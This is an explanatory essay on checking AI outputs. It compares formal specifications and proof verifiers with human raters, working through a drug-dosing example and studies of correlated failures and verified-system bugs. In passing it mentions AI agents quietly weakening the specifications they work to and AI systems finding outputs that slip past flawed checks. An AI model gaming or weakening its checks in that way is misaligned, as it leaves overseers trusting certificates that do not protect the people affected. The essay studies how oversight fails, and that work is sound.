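# One shared specification error or many separate rater errors: how each way of checking AI outputs fails as use and capability grow

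## Two places for human judgment: one specification or every output

Before anyone acts on an AI system's output, such as a computer program, a treatment plan or a power grid schedule, someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. People can specify once, in a formal language, which effects they will accept, and have a program test every output against that specification. Or they can read and judge each output themselves.

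The volume of AI output makes this choice hard to put off. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) reissued in May 2026, Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to verify that software has not kept pace. A reviewer who reads every line immediately falls behind. Reading only the specification may let the reviewer keep up, but the whole check then depends on that document being right.

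### Writing the specification once

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build the formal route from three parts:

- The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects of an AI system's output are acceptable.
- The world model is a mathematical description of how an output affects the world.
- The verifier is a program that checks a proof, or a bound on a probability, showing that the output meets the specification given the world model.

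Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs. It could confirm that no treatment plan prescribes more than three grams of a drug a day. To confirm that the drug in a patient's blood stays below a toxic level, it also needs a model of what the body does with that dose.

Let W be the set of ways the world might be that the world model allows, and S the set of effects that the specification accepts. For an output o, the verifier establishes:

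for every w in W, effect(o, w) is in S.

The guarantee covers only that line. It makes people safer only if the real world is a member of W and everything in S is acceptable, and no proof can establish either condition. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) states, "A proof is only as good as the statement it proves." Formal statements are also hard to read.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and propose discounting for it. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then an AI system that provably meets its specification over n steps deserves a confidence of (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, that is about 37 per cent. But the discount only helps someone who has a figure for ε, and nobody assigns a probability of error to an assumption they haven't noticed making. Their more general reply is that every strategy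 for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so other people can dispute them.

*(Correction: the last sentence above should begin "Their more general reply is harder to answer:".)*

In return, people get coverage, because the AI system must prove correctness for all cases. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple points out that this makes a proof checker much harder to game than a set of tests. People also don't have to understand the proof or the system that found it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof.

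As proofs become easier to produce, people have to take fewer things on trust. Ammann concludes that when verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that no further check covers. ARIA wants tools that help people audit the trust base by surfacing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee a much larger number of agents.

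Some software engineers already work this way. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes a case study in online banking in which nobody inspected the generated code line by line. Confidence came largely from reviewing the specification and from proving one conservation property. That proof carried over unchanged to a second version of the system with substantially more code. Philipp (2026) went further in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, where AI agents wrote every proof and every line of code, and a human reviewed only the specifications. The resulting checkers certified all 3,726 logic queries from 20 software packages.

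Philipp also froze each specification after review so that the agents working to it could not quietly weaken it. Freezing prevents tampering but does not make a specification correct, since "a wrong specification can be frozen." The project's reviews also found defects in published standards. One passage of SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers, conflicts with the solver z3 on 12,867 inputs when read literally. In an earlier paper, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp had already named a mismatch between a specification and its standard as the largest remaining risk.

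These are builders reporting on their own systems, all of which are software. The "world" in these cases is mostly a machine that other people designed, which is easier to model than a human body.

### Judging outputs one by one

Per-output evaluation needs no formal document. Human raters judge each output, or a sample of outputs, using whatever they know, including things nobody has thought to write down. But the work grows with the number of outputs. Because raters are scarce, developers often train a reward model to predict human ratings and use its predictions in place of raters' judgments.

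Dalrymple and colleagues rate human judgment low as a source of guarantees. They rank approaches to the safety specification from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. They put a pool of human judges working from "high-level intuitions and preferences" at level 1, and hand-written specifications for limited properties, such as a dose limit, at level 3.

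The ranking orders approaches by how much safety each would grant *if successfully implemented*. A correct dose limit may well be safer than a panel of attentive judges, but the ranking doesn't show whether a dose limit with a mistake in it would still be safer.

### A dosing example

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to write drug-dosing plans and can check them in either of two ways. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

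Under the formal arrangement, the specification caps the steady level of a drug in the blood at 20 milligrams per litre. In the patient model's only equation, the steady level equals the hourly dose divided by clearance, which is the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour. The model sets clearance at 6 litres an hour, a figure for healthy kidneys, so the verifier passes any plan up to 2,880 milligrams a day.

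The model mistakenly assumes that every patient has healthy kidneys. If a patient's kidneys clear only 2.4 litres an hour, her true ceiling is 1,152 milligrams a day. A plan to give her 2,400 milligrams a day still passes with a flawless proof, but it raises her blood level to about 42 milligrams per litre, more than twice the limit. Every plan that gives her between 1,152 and 2,880 milligrams a day also passes despite exceeding her ceiling. These plans belong to the specification gap, the set of harmful outputs that a flawed specification or world model lets through.

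Patients like her are common. *Widespread inappropriate prescribing for older people with reduced kidney function* (Thomas, Glidewell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the kidneys eliminate most medicines at a rate proportional to how fast they filter the blood, so a drug can build up when filtration slows. *Multicenter Renal Pharmacist Group*, a study from four German hospitals, cites estimates that impaired kidneys affect about 10 per cent of adults and 20 to 50 per cent of hospital patients. It also cites a finding that only a quarter of those affected knew about their condition, so the hospital cannot rely on patients to report it.

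A competent team probably wouldn't leave out the kidneys. The medical agent that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch comes with a world model covering the "complexities and nuances" of human physiology. The omission is a crude example of subtler errors, such as choosing the wrong formula for kidney function, which an auditor could easily approve. Doctors estimate kidney function with formulas that disagree. According to Thomas and colleagues, one family of formulas may overestimate it by 29 to 69 per cent as patients age, and for 22 per cent of older people the prescribing decision would depend on the choice of formula and on how the calculation treats body weight.

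Under the other arrangement, a pharmacist reads each plan. She may see the patient's blood results and cut the dose, but she may also miss them when she is busy. The record of human checking in this area is not reassuring. Across the studies that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, a median of 24.9 per cent of older primary-care patients had a prescription inappropriate for their kidney function, with a range of 0.6 to 49.1 per cent.

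Pharmacists seem to help reduce dosing errors. In *The Prevalence and Impact of Clinical Pharmacists’ Intervention on Drug-Related Problems*, their review of kidney patients' medicines reduced the number of excessive doses from 73 to 8, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* summarises a trial by Bhardwaja and colleagues of a system that warned pharmacists when a dose was too high for the patient's kidneys. The dosage error rate was 33 per cent with the warnings and 49 per cent without, so pharmacists still let many errors through even when warned.

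The resulting harm is less clear. An "inappropriate" dose is one that departs from guidance, and Thomas and colleagues found only five studies of the consequences, with mixed results. One large cohort showed an 8 per cent higher risk of death, while a study of the diabetes drug metformin found no increase. The rates of inappropriate dosing therefore don't measure how often harmful plans get past a pharmacist, but they do show that she is not an infallible standard for judging the proof.

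### Which errors count, and what failing gracefully means

The error to compare is false acceptance, in which a harmful output passes the check. This happens when the verifier certifies a plan to give 2,400 milligrams to the patient with weak kidneys, or when the pharmacist signs the same plan.

Both can also err in the other direction and refuse a safe plan. One reason to set these false rejections aside is that a refused plan comes back to someone who can rewrite it or ask for a second opinion, whereas an accepted plan goes to the patient. Philipp likewise writes that a checker that rejects a correct certificate "costs coverage, never soundness". Some specification designers deliberately accept this loss of coverage by writing conservative conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

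Comparing checks by their false acceptances is fair only if each check lets most good plans through. A check that rejected every plan would have no false acceptances, but it could still harm patients, for example by making one wait overnight for an antibiotic.

Any check will get worse as conditions get harder. Graceful degradation means the decline is gradual, visible and reversible. Four measures define this more precisely.

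Expected harm is the average damage from false acceptances across all possible outcomes, including those where the specification is wrong. It is the obvious measure to start with, but it doesn't show how much the damage varies between outcomes.

Spread of outcomes is part of what it hides. Imagine 1,000 dangerous plans a year. Pharmacists who each miss one in a hundred, independently of one another, will pass about ten of them, year after year. A specification with a one-in-a-hundred chance of containing an error that admits all 1,000 also passes ten on average, but the actual number is either none or 1,000. Someone who can absorb ten injuries and not a thousand has good reason to care about the difference. (Whether pharmacists' misses really are independent is another question.)

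Visibility of the error is how easily someone can notice that the check is failing. The certificate for the dangerous plan looks the same as the certificate for a safe one. Philipp had two separately built checkers examine most kinds of certificate, and found that this turned silent errors into visible disagreements. But both checkers used the same specification, so a mistake in it would not make them disagree. A second pharmacist, however, may look at a signed plan and object. In formal checking, a runtime monitor can provide some of the missing visibility. This is a program that compares observations during use with the world model's predictions and triggers a safe fallback when they differ.

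Recovery involves both repairing the check and undoing the damage. Once someone has found the kidney mistake, a programmer can correct the patient model and rerun the verifier on every plan on file. Retraining a hospital's pharmacists takes longer, and the trial of the warning system suggests that they would improve only partly. But correcting the model doesn't help patients who have already taken the drug, and there may be many more of them if the mistake stayed hidden for a year.

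Which way of checking does better on these four measures when the hospital goes from a hundred plans a day to a hundred thousand, and when the AI system writing the plans gets far better at finding ones that pass?

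## Independent, correlated and shared errors

Suppose two pharmacists each miss one in ten harmful dosing plans. We can't tell from this how often both miss the same plan. If they always miss the same plans, both miss one in ten, and the second reading adds nothing. If they never miss the same plan, the second reading catches every harmful plan the first missed.

Errors are independent if knowing that one occurred doesn't change the probability of another. The probabilities then multiply, so both pharmacists would miss the same plan one time in a hundred. More generally:

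P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two tend to miss the same plans and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance rescaled so that it is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide.

People who work separately don't necessarily err independently. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) complain that engineers use "independent" loosely for teams that merely don't talk to each other. Two pharmacists in separate rooms may make the same error because they learned the same flawed formula for kidney function.

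Reliability engineers usually speak of a common-cause failure when one cause makes several units fail, and of a common-mode failure when the units also fail in the same way. If a software update blanks one pharmacist's screen and shows another pharmacist last month's blood results, the failures have a common cause but different modes, and someone will notice the blank screen. If the update shows every pharmacist last month's results, the failures also share a mode, and nothing looks wrong. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky) describes the equivalent in machinery, where redundant equipment protects a system when one unit breaks, but not against a design fault repeated in every unit.

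Yes-or-no checks are especially prone to common-mode failure. If two programs both miscalculate a dose, they may produce different numbers, and the disagreement can reveal the error. But raters who misjudge a harmful plan all accept it, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Two meanings of "averaging out"

People sometimes say that human errors average out, and they can mean two quite different things.

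Averaging can correct individual errors. If five pharmacists vote on the same plan, three who notice an overdose can outvote two who don't, and the patient never takes the drug.

If each pharmacist reads different plans, no pharmacist catches another's mistakes. The pharmacists in the earlier example, who independently miss 1 per cent of harmful plans, let through about ten in 1,000, give or take three. With 100,000 harmful plans, they let through about 1,000, give or take 30. The error rate is much more predictable at the larger volume, because its typical variation falls from about a third of the expected figure to about 3 per cent. But about 1,000 patients still receive a harmful dose, and wrongly rejecting safe plans for other patients does not undo that harm.

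A hospital can plan for a predictable error rate and notice an unusual rise. But predicting the rate doesn't correct the errors, and most arrangements for checking AI outputs at scale assign at most one rater to each output.

### How much extra raters help

Suppose that several raters score how dangerous each plan is, and that someone takes the mean of their scores. Rater i's error on plan j has three parts:

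error = b + cⱼ + uᵢⱼ

Here b is an error that every rater makes on every plan, perhaps because they all trained on guidance that understates a drug's toxicity. The term cⱼ is an extra error that they all make on plan j, perhaps because the patient's chart is misleading, and uᵢⱼ is rater i's own error on plan j. Together, b and cⱼ make up the shared bias, which adding raters doesn't reduce.

Let σ² be the variance of each rater's error and ρ the correlation between any two raters. The variance of the sum of n errors is nσ² from the raters individually, plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the ways they vary together. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

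σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and ρσ² remains. The constant error b doesn't appear in the formula because variance measures only scatter around the average error. So raters can share the same constant error across all plans even when the measured correlation between their errors is low.

To see what a correlation costs, it helps to ask how many independent raters would give a mean with the same variance. This effective number of raters is:

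n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation (ρ) between raters' errors is 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about 9 independent raters. With 1,000 raters the equivalent number is 9.9, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10. Even this small correlation therefore makes most of a large panel redundant.

The same variance formula applies when each rater reads different plans, but ρ is now the correlation between misses on different plans. If the hospital gives every pharmacist the same faulty reference table, the variance in the share of missed plans no longer shrinks towards zero as the number of plans grows. At ρ = 1, either every plan is missed or none is, as with a specification error.

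Votes suffer in much the same way as averages. Suppose that each of five raters accepts 10 per cent of harmful plans and that the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three of them accept a harmful plan is:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.009

Now suppose that half of each rater's errors fall on plans where all five err together. These plans are 5 per cent of the total. On the other 95 per cent, each rater errs independently with a probability of about 5.3 per cent, which keeps the individual error rate at 10 per cent. The majority gets only about 0.13 per cent of those other plans wrong, but it gets all of the shared ones wrong:

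0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.051

The hospital could adopt a stricter rule that a single objection sends the plan back. The table shows how often a harmful plan would pass under each arrangement.

| A harmful plan passes if | Independent errors | Half of each rater's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| the only rater accepts it | 10% | 10% |
| at least three of five accept it | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| all five accept it | 0.001% | 5.0% |

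The stricter rule makes the panel nearly a thousand times safer if errors are independent, but hardly any safer if half of them are shared. Even then, the hospital still rejects safe plans because of the rule. Someone who knows only that each rater errs 10 per cent of the time can't tell which column applies.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether people who work separately make independent errors, using programmers rather than raters as subjects. At the time, engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Some were already using pairs of programs on aircraft and railways. The expected gains depended on the versions failing independently, which nobody had properly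 tested.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each write a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results for an input differed from those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests.

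Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their published failure rates would imply only about 127 inputs with joint failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

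The correlation is clearer in individual pairs. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one Californian version also failed on all 323. That Californian version failed on less than one in a thousand of all inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were simple geometry errors. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, they gave "surprisingly similar" answers.

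Supporters of program voting objected strongly. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) quotes the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, who argued that the experiment used classroom programmers following a casual process. The critics said that the program was too small, that there were too few acceptance tests, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

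Knight and Leveson are more convincing on the UCLA result, because a vote goes wrong when versions fail on the same input, even if their faults look different. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. On quality, their versions had failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that published failure rates, although one of those experiments may have used harder inputs. A NASA study of 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

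The critics had a better case on process. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that later projects with stricter controls produced fewer faults common to several versions. Knight and Leveson had also limited their conclusion to the one program they studied, and never claimed that voting was useless. By the figures in their reply, an average version failed about 700 times in a million, and three versions voting together failed about 40 times. That is a large improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed only once or twice.

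A test record with no joint failures wouldn't establish independence either. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure.

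### Why people who work apart fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain joint failure without supposing that anyone copied or conferred. Some cases are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programmers who might have written the program whose version would fail on input x. If someone picks two programmers at random, the probability that both versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

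P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate expected under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. The five raters who share half their errors fit this model, with θ equal to 1 on 5 per cent of plans and about 0.053 on the rest. Any two of them therefore err together on about 5.3 per cent of plans. Independence accounts for 1 percentage point of this, and the variance in difficulty accounts for the other 4.3.

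Errors can therefore be rare and still strongly dependent. If nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, the few remaining errors are probably on the few hard cases. In one example with assumed difficulties, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that it would take 17 versions to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula.

Adding raters makes errors more likely on cases that most raters would get wrong. If 60 per cent of potential raters would accept a particular harmful plan, a single rater accepts it 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five 68 per cent of the time, and a very large panel almost certainly. As a panel grows, its error rate can't settle below the share of cases that more than half of potential raters would get wrong.

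Bishop describes how the structure of a decision can make separate errors surface together, even when the difficulty doesn't come from anything people find confusing. For example, a pharmacist might reject a plan if it has a kidney problem, a drug interaction or an allergy risk. If she overlooks the kidney problem in a plan that also has an obvious interaction, she rejects it anyway, so her mistake stays hidden. Her kidney mistakes and those of other pharmacists matter only on plans with nothing else wrong, so they surface on the same plans. The missile program contained many such either-or conditions, so Bishop suggests it may have been close to a worst case. This is a more serious reservation about the experiment than the complaint about students.

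Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people develop by different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the cases that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the pair does better than independence predicts. In a small example Bishop gives from a reactor-protection project, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's could only produce a wrong 0, so the two never failed together.

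This is a reason for a hospital to look for a different kind of rater before hiring more of the same. At a correlation of 0.1, a tenth pharmacist raises the effective number of raters only from 5.0 to 5.3. A doctor who examines the patient may add more, even if she makes more mistakes overall, as long as she makes them on different plans. The hospital can't calculate how much more from the model, because, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes, its parameters are difficult to estimate. For people who judge AI outputs, the size of the correlation has to be measured.

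### The error that no vote could reveal

All 27 programmers worked from one specification. If it had stated a launch condition clearly but wrongly, careful programmers would all have implemented the wrong condition, and the vote would have been unanimous. The gold program followed the same requirements, so Knight and Leveson would have recorded a success. They acknowledge that a fault common to all 28 programs could have gone unseen, though they consider this very unlikely, and note that such a fault would have strengthened their case against independence.

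They had reason to trust the specification, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they attributed none of the common faults to it. The dependence they measured therefore came from the programmers alone, and any error in the specification would have added to it.

Bishop finds that the specification was the major cause of common faults in most of the early experiments. In one, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programmers' mistakes but only two of the specification faults.

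Separate readers can expose some specification errors. In the reactor-protection project, every fault found by comparing the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Because the programmers had filled the gaps differently, five of the seven faults appeared in only one version, where a comparison could catch them. A formal language removes much of this ambiguity, but the errors that remain are more likely to be clear statements of the wrong thing, which separate readers will interpret the same way.

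Philipp's two checkers, which shared a specification, were in this position. Within the specification gap, the correlation between correct verifiers is 1, so they amount to one effective check no matter how many the hospital runs.

Bishop warns that heavy investment in separate versions may only produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". Keeping people apart can even make errors in the specification harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers, which Boeing was relying on to catch mistakes in the requirements.

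## How one specification error reaches every verified output

The hospital's kidney mistake began when someone entered a clearance of 6 litres an hour into the patient model. A reviewer who was thinking of healthy adults approved the number. The team then froze the file, and everyone did their job properly from then on.

The plan is to give the patient with weak kidneys 2,400 milligrams a day, which is 100 milligrams an hour. The proof divides that rate by 6 litres an hour to get 16.7 milligrams per litre, which is below the limit of 20. Every step is valid, so the verifier issues a certificate, and a nurse gives the drug.

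The verifier raises no alarm because it compares the plan with the model, and those agree. Nobody compares the model with the patient. A second verifier would only repeat the first comparison, and the hospital's statistics wouldn't help much either. The mistake makes the verifier reject fewer plans, so the AI system may seem to have got better at dosing.

Let w* be the world as it really is. In the earlier notation, the specification gap is then:

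{o : effect(o, w) is in S for every w in W, but effect(o, w*) is harmful}

### Four ways to get it wrong

People can leave out a requirement altogether. The hospital's specification caps the level of the new drug but doesn't mention the others a patient takes. A plan can keep the new drug well under 20 milligrams per litre and still be dangerous because the patient takes it with an older prescription.

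They can also formalise the wrong concept. The doctors want the drug never to reach a toxic level, but the steady level in the specification is an average over the day. If a patient with healthy kidneys gets his 2,400 milligrams in one daily injection instead of a slow drip, his average is still 16.7 milligrams per litre. But if the drug spreads through the equivalent of 40 litres of fluid, its level jumps by 60 milligrams per litre straight after the injection, three times the cap.

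The kidney mistake is a false assumption in the world model. Even if the hospital had chosen the right cap, the verifier would still have compared it with a wrong prediction.

Finally, the proof can leave out part of the system. The verifier checks the plan, but not the program that turns the plan into settings for an infusion pump. If that program mixes up two units, the patient gets the wrong dose from a correct plan. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of control software used Imperial units and the software it fed expected metric ones (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008, *Probing the Improbable*).

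An auditor who reads the specification line by line with a doctor could notice that it caps an average, and one who compares the model with blood tests could find the problem with the clearance figure. Drug interactions and the pump program are harder to notice because the specification doesn't mention them.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems that came with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and must keep them consistent when machines crash or messages get lost. The protocols servers follow to do this are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers read the code, ran the servers on deliberately unreliable networks and disks, and spent more than eight months looking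 specifically for protocol bugs.

They found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere: 11 in or around the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, but IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to recognise and ignore the repeat. IronFleet's server did so anyway. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. An application that relied on the altered server could have carried out the same request twice.

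The developers disagreed that this was a mistake. They said they had known about it, that they didn't understand the guarantee to include handling each request exactly once, and that applications could filter out repeats themselves. They added a comment to the code saying so. The people who wrote the specification and the people who might rely on it therefore meant different things by the guarantee, and a proof can't show which of them is right.

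Chapar's specification bug was an incorrect check in an example program. The check should have confirmed that a photo was available once a post announcing it had appeared. Instead, it tested for the post again, so it could never fail.

A defect in the tools can affect as many outputs as one in the specification. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's messages too early, so if the prover crashed, for example by running out of memory, the build tool reported success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. A second, separately built checker like Philipp's might well have exposed this defect, but not the omission about repeated messages.

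The bugs also differed in how visible they were. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, which operators would notice. None of the specification or tool bugs made the existing servers misbehave. They removed protection against future programming mistakes, so they would have had no visible effect until someone made one.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. Their results also support formal verification, because mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs and the proofs seem to have removed the errors they covered.

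In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report a similar pattern in aviation, where no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements, even though engineers rely mainly on code reviews and tests and rarely use formal proofs. They attribute all modern failures to flaws in requirements validation, the work of establishing that the safety requirements cover every hazard. In the fatal crashes involving the Boeing 737's MCAS flight-control software, for example, the requirements didn't cover a fault in a single sensor.

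They divide safety engineering into eight steps and argue that the formal approach of Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly addresses only three: the world model, the safety specification and verification. It leaves out hazard analysis and requirements validation, which they count among the hardest and most failure-prone steps. They don't give a count of accidents, and the aviation industry they describe verifies its software slowly and expensively. An AI system that writes code in bulk could easily bring verification failures back. But if AI resembles aviation, proofs would mostly strengthen a step that already works.

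### Weaker guarantees for everyone, harm for some

A specification error can affect only some outputs. Suppose that 30 per cent of the hospital's patients have weak kidneys, and that one in ten of the certified plans for them exceeds what their kidneys can handle. Then 3 per cent of all certified plans are harmful and the other 97 per cent are fine, leaving aside any other errors. The model is accurate for patients with healthy kidneys.

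But every plan comes with the same kind of certificate, and someone who has only the certificate can't tell which patients the model fits. They thought they could be certain of each plan, but they should be 97 per cent confident, even though the error harms only patients whose plans fall in the gap.

The number of plans that fall in the gap can change even if the specification doesn't. If doctors prescribe the drug only in low doses, the mistake may do no damage for years. A new guideline that recommends higher doses, or an AI system that gets better at finding plans that pass, could then put hundreds of plans in the gap in a week.

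Errors that make the specification too strict are easier to find. If the model set clearance too low, the verifier would reject plans that doctors know to be safe, and the doctors would complain. Because nobody complains about a plan that passes, a team that corrects its specification in response to complaints will tend to remove the errors that make it too strict and keep the ones that make it too lax.

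### The risk that a proof leaves behind

Let "model right" mean that both the world model and the specification are right. Then:

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

If the verifier works, a proof that covers every case makes the first product zero. All the remaining risk is then in the second product, and a better proof from the same model doesn't reduce it.

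Ord and colleagues made this point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risks, such as an asteroid impact or an accident at a particle accelerator. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

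An error rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. One estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction.

Similarly, if there is a 1 per cent chance that the hospital's model contains the kidney mistake, and the mistake makes 3 per cent of plans harmful, the risk from this source is 3 in 10,000 per plan. Suppose the verifier gives a bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof. If engineers improve that bound from one in a million to one in a billion, the total risk falls from about 3.01 to 3.00 in 10,000. Halving the chance of the kidney mistake would roughly halve the total risk.

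To find out where an argument might fail, Ord and colleagues separate its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(argument sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

To estimate how often calculations go wrong, they looked at hospitals, where people have every reason to get simple sums right. In the studies they cite, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involved a dose error. They guess that careful risk analysts might make a mistake in one simple calculation in a thousand. A proof checker removes nearly all such mistakes, which would help a hospital, but it doesn't change the other two factors.

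When the calculated risk is close to zero, correcting almost any flaw in the argument raises the estimate, because the risk can hardly be lower. With a moderate risk, a flaw might just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. Doubt about the model therefore barely changes an estimate of 10 per cent, but it can raise an estimate of one in a billion many times over.

Guarantees can be useful even though any argument for them might be flawed. The remaining risk can be small enough for what is at stake, and a second argument that doesn't share the first one's flaws reduces it further. Several specifications might do the same for a verified system, if they don't all contain the same mistake.

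### One fault or a thousand

Dalrymple and colleagues propose the discount (1 − ε)^n for an unreliable world model. The earlier figure of 37 per cent for 1,000 steps is exact if the errors are independent and every error breaks the specification. A specification error differs because it is a single fault behind all the steps.

The table compares several ways of arranging errors over 1,000 steps. In each, a step goes wrong with an average probability of one in a thousand, so the average number of wrong steps is one.

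| How the errors arise | Chance that no step goes wrong | Wrong steps if any go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 37% | usually one or two |
| From a shared fault with a 1% chance of existing, which spoils a tenth of steps | 99% | about 100 |
| From a shared fault with a 0.1% chance of existing, which spoils every step | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| At exactly one step in every run | 0% | one |

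If a fault spoils every step, the discount greatly underestimates the chance of a clean run and doesn't show how bad the other runs are. The kidney mistake seems more like the fault that spoils a tenth of steps, because it is present in every proof but does damage only when a plan falls in the gap.

The 99.9 per cent is the level of confidence in one document, the patient model, not a share of hospitals. If a thousand hospitals use that model, either all of them have the fault or none does.

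The formula can also be too optimistic, as the case with exactly one error per run shows. Suppose a sensor recalibrates itself once in every thousand readings, at an unpredictable moment, and gives a false reading when it does. Each reading has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, yet every run of a thousand contains a false one. The discount is a lower bound only if ε is the highest chance that the model goes wrong at any step *given that it has been right so far*. For the sensor, that chance reaches 1 at the last reading of a run if all the earlier ones were correct.

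### How often AI systems write the wrong specification

All these calculations depend on how often specifications are wrong. Some recent figures come from AI systems that translate ordinary language into formal statements. These figures are relevant because Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write specifications by suggesting new ones and criticising proposed ones.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for specifications instead of solutions. They turned each specification into a program that could accept or reject answers, and ran it on the site's official tests and on "hacks", cases that contestants devise to break each other's solutions. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8 per cent of the problems. Other leading systems managed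 51 to 58 per cent, and often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

A simple example is a program that searches for the first position of a number in a list. One faulty specification requires the number to be at the position the program returns, but doesn't require that position to be the first where the number occurs. A program that returns a later position would pass.

Some of the failed specifications were too strict and rejected good answers, so the failure rates overstate how often a specification would let harm through. But success rates fell steadily as the researchers added tests, which suggests that some specifications that passed are also wrong. Asking another AI system to review the specifications wasn't a good substitute for testing, because it missed 26 per cent of the failures the tests caught.

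*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checked specifications by comparing two versions of each. For each of 3,037 programming problems, AI systems defined a correct answer both in logical form and in a form that a computer can run, then tried to prove that the two definitions agree. The attempted proofs exposed errors in 31 problems, all of which had passed both tests and AI judges.

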